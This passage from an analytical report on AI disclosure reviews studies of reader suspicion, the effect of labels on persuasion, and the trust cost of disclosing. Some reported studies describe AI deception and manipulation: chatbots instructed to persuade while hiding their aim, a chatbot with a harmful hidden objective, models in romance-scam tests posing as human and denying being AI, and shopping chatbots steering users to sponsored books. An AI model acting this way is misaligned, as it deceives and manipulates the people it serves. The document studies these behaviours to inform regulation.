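Book reviews are useful evidence because nobody prompts the reviewers to think about AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in February and March 2026. He used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. For books about generative AI, it flagged 13 of 37 reviews, or 35%, and the 13 flagged reviews covered only three titles. In the other categories, the share ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

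Two of the 38 reviews contained no accusation of AI use. Of the other 36, eight relied mainly on the style of the prose, seven relied mainly on shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Some reviewers of gardening books had better grounds, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures that looked AI-generated. Two reviewers accused books published before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have helped write them. Both reviewers seem to have meant that the prose was dull.

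Dibia counted only critical reviews, mainly those that Amazon ranks as most helpful, so the 4.4% is not the share of readers who suspect AI. A reader can have doubts and not mention them, or have doubts and still enjoy the book. But the reviews do suggest that readers become suspicious when the subject brings AI to mind or when they see a fault. If that is right, a firm whose AI writes good letters about ordinary subjects will arouse the least suspicion. Reading more carefully can't solve this, because people are poor at detecting AI text. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles correctly 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

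Whether people suspect AI also depends on the channel. In the persuasion experiment with 1,500 British adults, nearly everyone recognised an unlabelled chatbot. People readily make that guess in a chat window because they have met chatbots there before and the replies come instantly. An email from a named friend or doctor offers neither clue, and the recipient already assumes that person wrote it.

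Academic readers are warier. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) found that readers of research summaries without an AI disclosure began to speculate about where the text came from. Molnar told Dolan that he and his colleagues might be living in a bubble, since university teachers now routinely look for AI in their students' work. He is testing whether high stakes make people suspicious elsewhere, but his first experiment gives little support to that idea. Among people told that the email could have been written by a person or by AI, implied suspicion of AI was lowest for the analyst's job application (14%) and highest for the nanny's (24%).

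### How a question creates an assumption

In the email experiment, people who knew nothing gave Alex 0.43, and people who heard that the email could have come from a chatbot gave 0.13. The second group did not learn what Alex had done, so raising the possibility was enough to create suspicion. Researchers who ask "Do you think AI wrote this?" in a survey also raise the possibility, and then record the answer as something the respondent already believed.

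The Reuters Institute's question on checking has a similar problem. It begins "How often, if at all, do you think human editors check AI outputs", which presupposes that newsrooms have AI outputs to check. Someone who thinks reporters write everything has no suitable answer except "don't know". Another question asked how often news media carry out various tasks mostly with AI and "with some human oversight", so respondents had to accept the oversight before they could answer. Both questions are reasonable for tracking opinion over time, but they can't show what a reader assumes when she opens an article.

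The wording of a question can also push people towards trust. If a researcher asks patients, "Did a doctor read this message before the clinic sent it?", some who have never thought about it will say yes because they think a clinic ought to work that way. If she instead asks, "Did the clinic's software send this automatically?", some of the same patients may say yes. In a lawsuit, the regulator would prefer the first wording and the clinic the second.

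The safest way to learn what people assume is to measure their reactions without mentioning AI. Zhu and Molnar compared ratings of the same email under different conditions and asked about AI only afterwards. This method works only if people react quite differently to messages they know are from humans and messages they know are from AI, and the Duke patients barely did. This may not matter much for deception law, because a belief about authorship that doesn't change people's reactions would probably fail the test of materiality anyway.

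### When readers want to be told

What people assume about human involvement is a separate question from when they want AI use disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 American adults a short description of someone writing with AI's help. Participants imagined being either the reader or the writer and answered yes or no when asked whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in the purpose of the text and in four features of how the writer had used AI.

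The odds that readers wanted disclosure were about 2.6 times as high if the writer had copied the AI's text more or less directly. Readers were less likely to want it if the writer could have produced something comparable alone, or had steered the AI towards a definite plan. The writer's effort had no significant effect, and neither did whether readers would use the text to judge the writer, to learn something or to be entertained.

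Fang and colleagues report that when writers let the AI take the lead, they had about 80% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. When writers steered the AI, they were more inclined to disclose and readers were less inclined to demand it, which together almost closed the gap (−1.59 + 1.55 = −0.04 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale). Readers and writers therefore disagree mostly about texts in which AI made the decisions. A voluntary system would work worst for these texts, because writers are least inclined to disclose when readers most want them to.

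News readers also distinguish between AI writing and AI editing. In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, 47% wanted a label if AI had mostly written the text of an article, even with some human oversight, but 32% wanted one if it had edited spelling and grammar. Only 5% thought none of the listed uses needed a label.

Cavalier and colleagues also asked the patients who had answered the main survey to rank five versions of a notice, and 893 replied. The most popular, which 33% put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The researchers had worded all five to make patients feel comfortable. The most popular version credits the doctor and mentions the software last. If software wrote the whole draft and the doctor only glanced at it, that notice is at best half true. Its popularity may show what patients hope has happened, so a clinic that chose its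 notice by vote could end up with a misleading one.

### What people assume and what they are entitled to expect

Suppose two newspapers publish AI summaries that no editor has read, and neither tells its readers. Readers of the first paper trust it and assume that editors check everything, while readers of the second think its journalists are careless and assume that nobody checks. If failing to disclose is wrong only when it contradicts what readers assume, the first paper misleads most of its readers and the second misleads few. The second paper is then largely excused for the same conduct because it has a bad reputation.

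Readers are entitled to some things whether or not they expect them, so a survey of what people assume can't show what they are entitled to. An entitlement can come from a promise, as in the insurers' plan documents, from a professional duty, such as a doctor's duty of care to a patient, or from a statute. Only a quarter of Britons think that editors regularly check AI outputs, but a publisher covered by Article 50(4) of the AI Act must still either have someone review an AI-generated text that informs the public or label it.

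People may also assume more than they are entitled to. Participants in Zhu and Molnar's experiments assumed that Alex had written the thank-you note, but no rule requires friends to write their own. They may have been disappointed to learn otherwise, and some called Alex lazy. Their reaction gives Alex a reason to be careful, but it hardly justifies a law requiring disclosure.

The reasonable-consumer test in deception law depends on evidence of what people believe, but it also leaves judges some room to consider what people ought to be able to expect. Judges could therefore hold that a patient may rely on a doctor's signature even after many patients have stopped doing so. The more they rule this way, the less the test depends on evidence of belief, and the closer it comes to a right to be told.

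### What happens as AI use becomes expected

A duty to disclose AI use that depends on what people assume weakens as they learn to expect AI. In the invented clinic survey, silence misled a net 18% of patients in a way that would have changed what they did. Suppose that a few years later half of those patients have come to expect AI messages that no human has reviewed. The figure falls to 9%, just below the lower of the two percentages in the Firestone case. The remaining 9% are worse off, because they are still mistaken and now have a weaker case for legal protection.

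Firms can cause this unintentionally. When patients find out that their clinic sends drafts without reading them, some learn not to rely on the signature. These doubts then also hurt clinics that do read their drafts.

Zhu and Molnar's formula shows how the penalty shifts to people who write their own messages. The table applies the formula to the ratings from their first experiment, on the assumption that people's reactions to messages they know were written by AI or by a human do not change.

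| Average suspicion of AI | Rating of a message with no notice | What a silent AI user gains | What a person who wrote it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | −0.67 | 0.27 | 1.06 |

When nobody is suspicious, Alex gets full credit for an email that a chatbot wrote. At 80% suspicion, Alex gains little by hiding the chatbot, but someone who spent an hour on the email gets almost no credit for it. Not disclosing AI use then deceives fewer people, but it hurts honest writers, who usually can't prove it when they say they wrote a message themselves.

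There is more evidence so far that people have noticed AI than that they have stopped assuming a human is involved. In the six Reuters countries, the share using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and the share who think journalists regularly use it to write articles rose from 27% to 34%. Belief that editors check hardly changed, and participants in Zhu and Molnar's second experiment were no more suspicious than those in the first. But that experiment dates from the middle of 2025, and the assumption of human involvement may have weakened since.

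The assumptions may also fade at different speeds. Patients could come to expect software to draft the messages they receive long before they stop expecting a doctor to read them. A rule based on false beliefs about authorship would then stop applying before one based on false beliefs about review, which might last for years.

Article 50(1) is less affected by this change, but its exception for obvious cases still depends on what people expect. As more people assume that a helpdesk chat is AI, providers will argue that they no longer need to disclose it.

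## Whether being told changes what people do

One argument for AI notices is that people who know they are dealing with a machine will judge its messages more carefully. Researchers can test this by giving people the same message with and without a notice, then comparing what they believe or choose. In these tests, notices that reveal only that AI is involved have had little effect, while notices about what the AI is trying to achieve have had more effect.

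### The campaign chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the closest test of the EU's chatbot rule, Article 50(1), in the last week of July 2026, days before the rule took effect. Each of their 1,500 British participants rated a policy, chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It used the prompt that had worked best in an earlier British study, with instructions to lead with facts and evidence and not reveal its aim. It had no information about which group a participant was in, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to the group.

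In the chatbot study described earlier, one group saw no notice, another saw an AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions. The label was hard to miss. Participants in the two labelled groups spent at least ten seconds on a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their partner was a chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the third group, the card also had a box that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

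Attitudes moved about as far with the AI label (13.1 points) as with no notice (12.6), and half as far with the instructions (6.3). An ordinary statistical test can't establish that the label had no effect, even though the first two figures differ by only half a point. It can only fail to find an effect, perhaps because the sample was too small.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect big enough to matter. Before collecting data, they set that threshold at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, they estimated that the label added 0.06 points, give or take about two points. That whole range falls within the threshold, so the label met the test for equivalence to no label.

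The limit is generous, because it is more than a quarter of the chatbot's 12.6-point effect, and a label that cut persuasion by a quarter would be useful. But the measured range is narrower, so the label removed at most about two points.

Participants noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. But nearly everyone already knew the information it contained, and 29.5% of the group shown no label falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

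The instructions did tell people something new, and those who received them argued back more. During the chat, 15.5% of them wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the group without a notice. They also stayed slightly longer, so the smaller shift didn't come from people leaving early. Only 79% later remembered the disclosure about the chatbot's purpose. If the disclosure worked only on those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points, compared with 6.7 across the group.

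The researchers list several limits. They tested one model with one style of persuasion, on policies they had picked because an earlier chatbot had changed minds about them (though the instructions also worked on the less persuadable half). People may stop noticing such a disclosure after seeing it many times. A campaign could also lie about its purpose.

Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas someone at home can close the window. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards, only 15 quit before the chat began, but the researchers were paying them to stay. A notice could have its largest effect on whether people start talking to a chatbot, which this experiment couldn't measure.

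### Pointing out the tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) went further in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by disclosing manipulation as it happened. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, an interface called DISARM tagged manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive behind it. Those participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures.

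Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. That version of the chatbot was so pushy that many had already noticed the manipulation, and they had little interest in the disclosures. The researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main study. The interviewees' low interest fits the campaign experiment, where people also already knew what the AI label disclosed.

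The 78% figure probably overstates how well such a tool would work outside a laboratory. The researchers built both the manipulative chatbot and the interface that exposed it, but a firm that manipulates its customers has no reason to install DISARM. An independent tool would have to infer the firm's aims from the chatbot's replies.

Warning people about a system's motives can also make them distrust other systems. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants led to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions.

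### When the label is news

If AI labels fail only because people already know AI is involved, they should work where people are unsure. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

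Among readers with no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave most readers new information, and nearly 95% of those who saw it believed it. But it made no measurable difference to how persuasive the messages were. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points.

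The label described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so readers had little reason to doubt them. Older readers did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the same in conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and a chatbot then argued against it. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, whichever they had been told.

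The word "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. Of the people told their partner was an expert, 45% clearly thought it was a person, based on their comments afterwards, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded people with facts and evidence, which work as well from a machine as from a person.

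Health may be an exception. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought their partner was human. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which seems to explain much of the gap. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might find a machine less threatening to argue with.

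The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained had similar starting beliefs, ages and levels of education, but they may have been more trusting, and trusting people may be easier to persuade. The gap between the two labels could therefore be smaller than six points.

If the result holds, identity notices have a drawback in health care. The chatbot was less effective at correcting false beliefs when people knew what it was. A notice weakens good advice as well as bad, so whether it protects a patient depends on whether the advice she gets is good.

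A label can also lower people's opinion of a text without changing the conclusion they draw from it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. Similarly, the sycophancy warnings described earlier changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

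### "Sponsored" labels on a chatbot that sells

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured which book people chose. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

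| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

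Chance alone would give about 20%, so listing sponsored books first had little effect in either format. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate, and the five models did not differ significantly.

The share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that is not statistically significant. But Salvi and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, and the margin of error is roughly seven points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. They also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even a 12-point reduction would leave almost half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

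The chatbot's methods help explain why the labels had so little effect. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot praised it and also added caveats to the others or described them flatly. The "Sponsored" label appeared on the promoted book, but nothing showed that the chatbot was subtly playing down the others. The labels also didn't make the models push sponsored books any less, and the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

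After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the whole experiment and offered the choice again. In each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. The fall was as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they must have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

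Disclosing intent may not always work. Warning shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products came close to disclosing its purpose, but it removed only about 15% of the extra sponsored choices that persuasion had produced. By comparison, the campaign chatbot's instructions removed about half of the shift in attitudes.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The stakes may matter too. Someone who already has an opinion on a policy can defend it, but a reader looking for a novel may be content with a sponsored one that sounds good. People might resist more if they were choosing a pension.

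### Pictures, videos and impostors

Labels work better on misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing AI images that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small but real effect, and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. But the AI label barely changed whether people said they would share the post. Both experiments ran in late 2023, when fewer people had seen many such images.

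*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, reviews the research and finds that labels can make people doubt true claims that come with AI images and can make unlabelled misleading images more believable. Readers seem to treat a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine, so a platform that labels only some AI images may make the others more misleading.

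Warnings have a larger effect on deepfakes. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a fake video in which a fictional official admits to taking a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, with 275 people, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a warning that this specific video was a deepfake. A control group averaged −0.29 after watching a real video in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

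The warning therefore removed 1.52 of the 2.43 points that the fake confession added, or a little over 60%. The rest remained even among people who believed the warning. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have treated the video as part of the story they were judging, so the remaining influence may be smaller in real life. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also had a drawback, because it lowered the guilt rating for a genuine video from 2.18 to 1.49.

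People also sometimes fail to recognise an AI in live conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked in text-based groups of three, some of which included AI teammates. Participants judged 52% of the AI teammates to be human and 32% to be AI, and were unsure about the rest. A notice identifying the AI teammates would have told most participants something new, but the study did not include one.

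Fraud is the most worrying case of this kind. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied scams in which criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection before proposing a fake investment. They had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and told them that both were human. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The sample is tiny, but the study is one of the few to test people who weren't expecting an AI.

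A notice might help such victims a great deal, but criminals won't provide one. The companies that make the underlying models could build in disclosure, but when Gressel and colleagues tested models from the major companies, the models readily posed as humans and denied being AI, even when prompted to disclose it. Phone scams raise the same problem, since people struggle to tell synthetic speech from real recordings, according to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). Because scammers can ignore any notice rule, the best defence may be advice that works whoever is calling, such as hanging up and ringing the bank.

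### Reminders in companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions requires platforms to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person and that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion".

Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, doubts that reminding people a chatbot isn't human will keep them from becoming too dependent on it, as legislators hope. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), she explains the commentary on such reminders that she wrote with Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Several studies show that people who feel attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human and become attached anyway, so the notice repeats what they know, as it did with the campaign chatbot.

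She also argues that reminders could do harm. People confide in chatbots partly because they think a machine won't judge them, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could deepen the dependency it aims to prevent. It could also distress someone who takes comfort from the chatbot and is already sad that it isn't real. For a few isolated users, she fears, a reminder that they can't be with their only companion in this world could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join it. The risk probably depends on the topic of conversation, according to UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

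The evidence that reminders cause harm is as indirect as the evidence that they help. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius reason from research on attachment and loneliness, not from a trial that gave reminders to only some users, and they call for research on wording and timing. A reminder might also help whatever it says, because any interruption after three hours gives a person a chance to stop. If that is why reminders work, a suggestion to take a break would work too, without telling a lonely person that her companion feels nothing.

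These worries concern repeated reminders to people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot. They hardly apply to a notice at the start of a chat about a lost parcel, but they are a good reason to test reminders before more states require them.

### Which notices change conduct

A notice seems to change what people do if it tells them something they didn't know and that fact undermines their reason for accepting the message. An AI label in a chat window usually has no effect because people already know they are talking to an AI. People often don't know that an unsigned policy message was written by AI, but that doesn't make its arguments weaker. A deepfake warning works, at least partly, because a confession is worthless as evidence if the man never made it. Being told the campaign chatbot's instructions gave people a reason to ask what it had left out.

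The book experiment suggests that people also need another source of information to make use of a disclosure. The shoppers knew the chatbot was promoting certain books, but most of what they knew about the alternatives came from the same chatbot. A shopper with independent reviews might have made better use of the warning.

It would therefore be useful to tell the helpdesk customer that the chatbot has instructions to offer store credit before a refund, and this would work best if she could also see the refund policy. Telling her "You are chatting with an AI system" would probably change little about what she accepts, though she may still be entitled to that notice.

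For the clinic, "No doctor has read this message" is a more promising notice than "Written with the help of AI". Most patients probably assume that a doctor has read a message with his name on it, and they rely on it because of his judgement. A patient who learned that nobody had read it could ring the clinic before deciding to stay at home. However, none of these experiments tested a notice about human review. In the Duke survey, which is the closest evidence, crediting AI with the message lowered patients' satisfaction only slightly. The survey measured how patients felt about a reply, so a clinic would still need to find out whether the notice led them to call.

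## What disclosure costs those who disclose

An AI label can lower people's opinion of whoever used the AI, even if it doesn't change their decisions. If disclosing AI use loses firms trust that they would keep by staying silent, some will evade a disclosure duty, and others will give up AI tools that would have served their customers well.

### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell in every experiment when someone disclosed AI use. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted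 graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Disclosure lowered trust even when Schilke and Reimann used gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Trust also fell among people who used AI often.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that the person no longer seems to be doing the job properly. People still expect human effort in writing and thinking. Their follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), splits legitimacy into three parts: whether the behaviour is normal for the job, whether the person seems committed to the work, and whether the result reflects the person's own judgement.

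In the follow-up, Americans were asked to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of the 130 participants, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some said that it wasn't common practice, and others that she was "taking the easy route". In a separate experiment, disclosure made a person's behaviour seem less normal and the person seem less committed, less authentic and less trustworthy. Seeming less normal may have made the person seem less committed and authentic, and so less trustworthy, but the experiment is better evidence that disclosure lowered these ratings than that one rating caused the next.

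If people penalize disclosure because AI use seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether it will. Doubts about commitment may last longer, because a professor who leaves the grading to software has spent less time on the essays even if many colleagues do the same.

Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosing it may be the better policy, but whether it is depends on how likely exposure is.

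### Phone calls from a machine

Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) reported a much larger penalty in *Machines vs. Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a scripted sales call from a chatbot or an employee. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with them and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

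The loss was smaller if the chatbot disclosed later in the call, or if the customer had experience with AI. A firm in the EU could no longer reduce the loss by disclosing late, because Article 50 requires disclosure by the first interaction.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a much smaller loss in a later field experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches lorry drivers with loads. Its chatbot called 11,000 drivers, and disclosure at the start made them about 11% less likely to respond. The difference from Luo and colleagues' 80% is not evidence that the penalty shrank over time, because they measured purchases from a sales call, whereas Xu and colleagues measured responses to a dispatcher. A driver who wants work has a reason to listen to either a person or a machine.

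Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words. Drivers became 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to say they would take the order, and results improved even when the chatbot had identified itself as a chatbot. So a firm can disclose the AI and still recover some of its losses by making it sound more human. This is a little troubling, since a human-sounding voice also makes the AI harder to recognise.

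Some studies find little or no penalty, or one that depends on how detailed the notice is. Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with an AI voice agent and found no evidence that disclosure affected trust. In the Duke survey, crediting AI lowered patients' satisfaction only slightly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, found that a one-line notice didn't lower trust, but a detailed one reduced both trust and subscriptions. Both notices made readers check sources more often. The sample is very small, but if the result holds, newspapers have a reason to disclose no more than the law requires.

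### Readers who already suspect AI

Disclosure may help the person who discloses when readers are already suspicious. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people, most of them with experience of machine-learning research, judged summaries of papers that predate ChatGPT. Each paper had three summaries: the original, a version of it edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The researchers told some readers where each summary came from and asked the rest to guess. Readers rated their trust from −2 to 2.

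| Summary | Trust among readers who had to guess | Trust among readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who had to guess a summary's source did no better than chance. They looked for signs of AI, while the informed readers looked more at whether the summary gave evidence for its results. When readers saw all three summaries and were told where each came from, 55% preferred the AI-edited one. Disclosure also helped human authors, because readers no longer had to wonder whether they had used AI.

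The researchers provided the labels, so no author had to admit using AI. Asking people to guess may also have made them more suspicious, as raising the possibility of AI did with Alex's emails. Trust was significantly above neutral among informed readers but not among guessers, which is weaker evidence of a difference than directly comparing the two groups would be.

About a third of the readers, whom Akpinar and colleagues call "Optimists", disagreed that authors should always disclose AI help. One worried that disclosure would let bias for or against AI influence paper reviews. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested a similar concern with six AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires a statement of AI use, and changed only that statement. The reviewers then rated the versions on a ten-point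 scale.

Leysen and colleagues tested how disclosing AI use affected ratings from six AI reviewers, but didn't test human reviewers. Disclosing that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings. Disclosing that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, lowered three reviewers' ratings by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. All six gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything. In a simulation where one AI reviewer accepted the top 27% of papers, disclosing the agent's role raised the risk of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points for a paper that would otherwise have been accepted.

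Colleagues may care more about whether the sender checked AI-assisted work than about disclosure. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 64% wrote that the sender should read and verify it, and 12% that the sender should say AI was involved and how much. Another 5% rejected any special duty to disclose or reversed it. Some found AI too ordinary to mention, and some thought it irresponsible not to use it. Because people answered in their own words, the 12% includes only those who thought to mention disclosure, and more would probably have agreed if asked.

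Fourteen people objected to senders who attach a note asking the reader to verify AI output. One described it as "subcontracting the work to ME!" This is also a trust penalty, but these people were annoyed that the sender hadn't checked the output, and the note was only how they found out.

### When silence pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A design studio has 100 clients, each worth €1,000 in profit a year, and starts using AI for first drafts, which saves it €15,000 a year. If it tells its clients, ten leave, which costs it €10,000 a year. If it says nothing and someone exposes it, 40 leave, which costs it €40,000 a year. The chance of exposure is 5% a year.

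Disclosing costs the studio €10,000 for certain. With a 5% chance of exposure, staying silent costs 5% × €40,000 = €2,000 on average, which is €8,000 less. Disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 10,000 ÷ 40,000 = 25%. Schilke and Reimann's advice to be upfront therefore suits people whose AI use will probably come out, but following it would lose this studio money.

People who use AI for text without disclosing it probably have a low chance of being caught. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which experts and the best detectors did only slightly better than chance at identifying AI text. Leysen and colleagues cite an analysis of journals in early 2025 that found about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Some of the 40 may have used AI only for light editing that their journals didn't require them to report.

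A duty to disclose can also deter useful uses of AI. If AI saved only €6,000, an honest studio would lose €4,000 by using it and would go back to drafting by hand. The ten clients who objected would be happy with that, but the other 90 might have preferred faster or cheaper work.

Now suppose the law requires every studio to disclose, with a €50,000 fine for those that don't. Disclosing may also lose a studio fewer clients. Under a voluntary system, some of the ten departing clients go to rivals that use AI and don't mention it. Once those rivals disclose too, a client who wants hand-drawn work has to find a studio that draws by hand, so perhaps only three leave.

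| Yearly cost to the studio | Few rivals disclose | All rivals disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing | €10,000 | €3,000 |
| Silence, with no fine | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Silence, with a €50,000 fine | €4,500 | €4,500 |

With this fine, disclosing is cheaper than evading the rule only if rivals also disclose. If most of them evade it, making disclosure cheaper would take a fine above €160,000 or enough inspections to raise the chance of exposure above 11%. A regulator might therefore need to enforce a new duty strictly at first and could relax enforcement later.

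Firms can also meet a disclosure requirement while understating what AI did. Leysen and colleagues read 160 real disclosure statements from ICLR 2027. None denied using AI, so the requirement got authors to disclose something, but some statements were as vague as "Assist with writing this paper". Only 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own, the kind of use that some AI reviewers penalised.

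### Unearned credit for unlabelled work

The studio gains by staying silent about its AI use because its clients assume it works by hand. Labels on other people's work can strengthen that assumption. Research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) shows that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after someone explains the labelling policy. The misleading images described earlier can also become more believable when they are unlabelled, although a real photograph can appear beside a false claim.

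Good AI work may benefit the most from going unlabelled. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art, people who see no labels tend to think humans made the works they like, whether or not that is true. The study can't show whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it. Either way, an unlabelled AI picture that people like gets credit for human skill.

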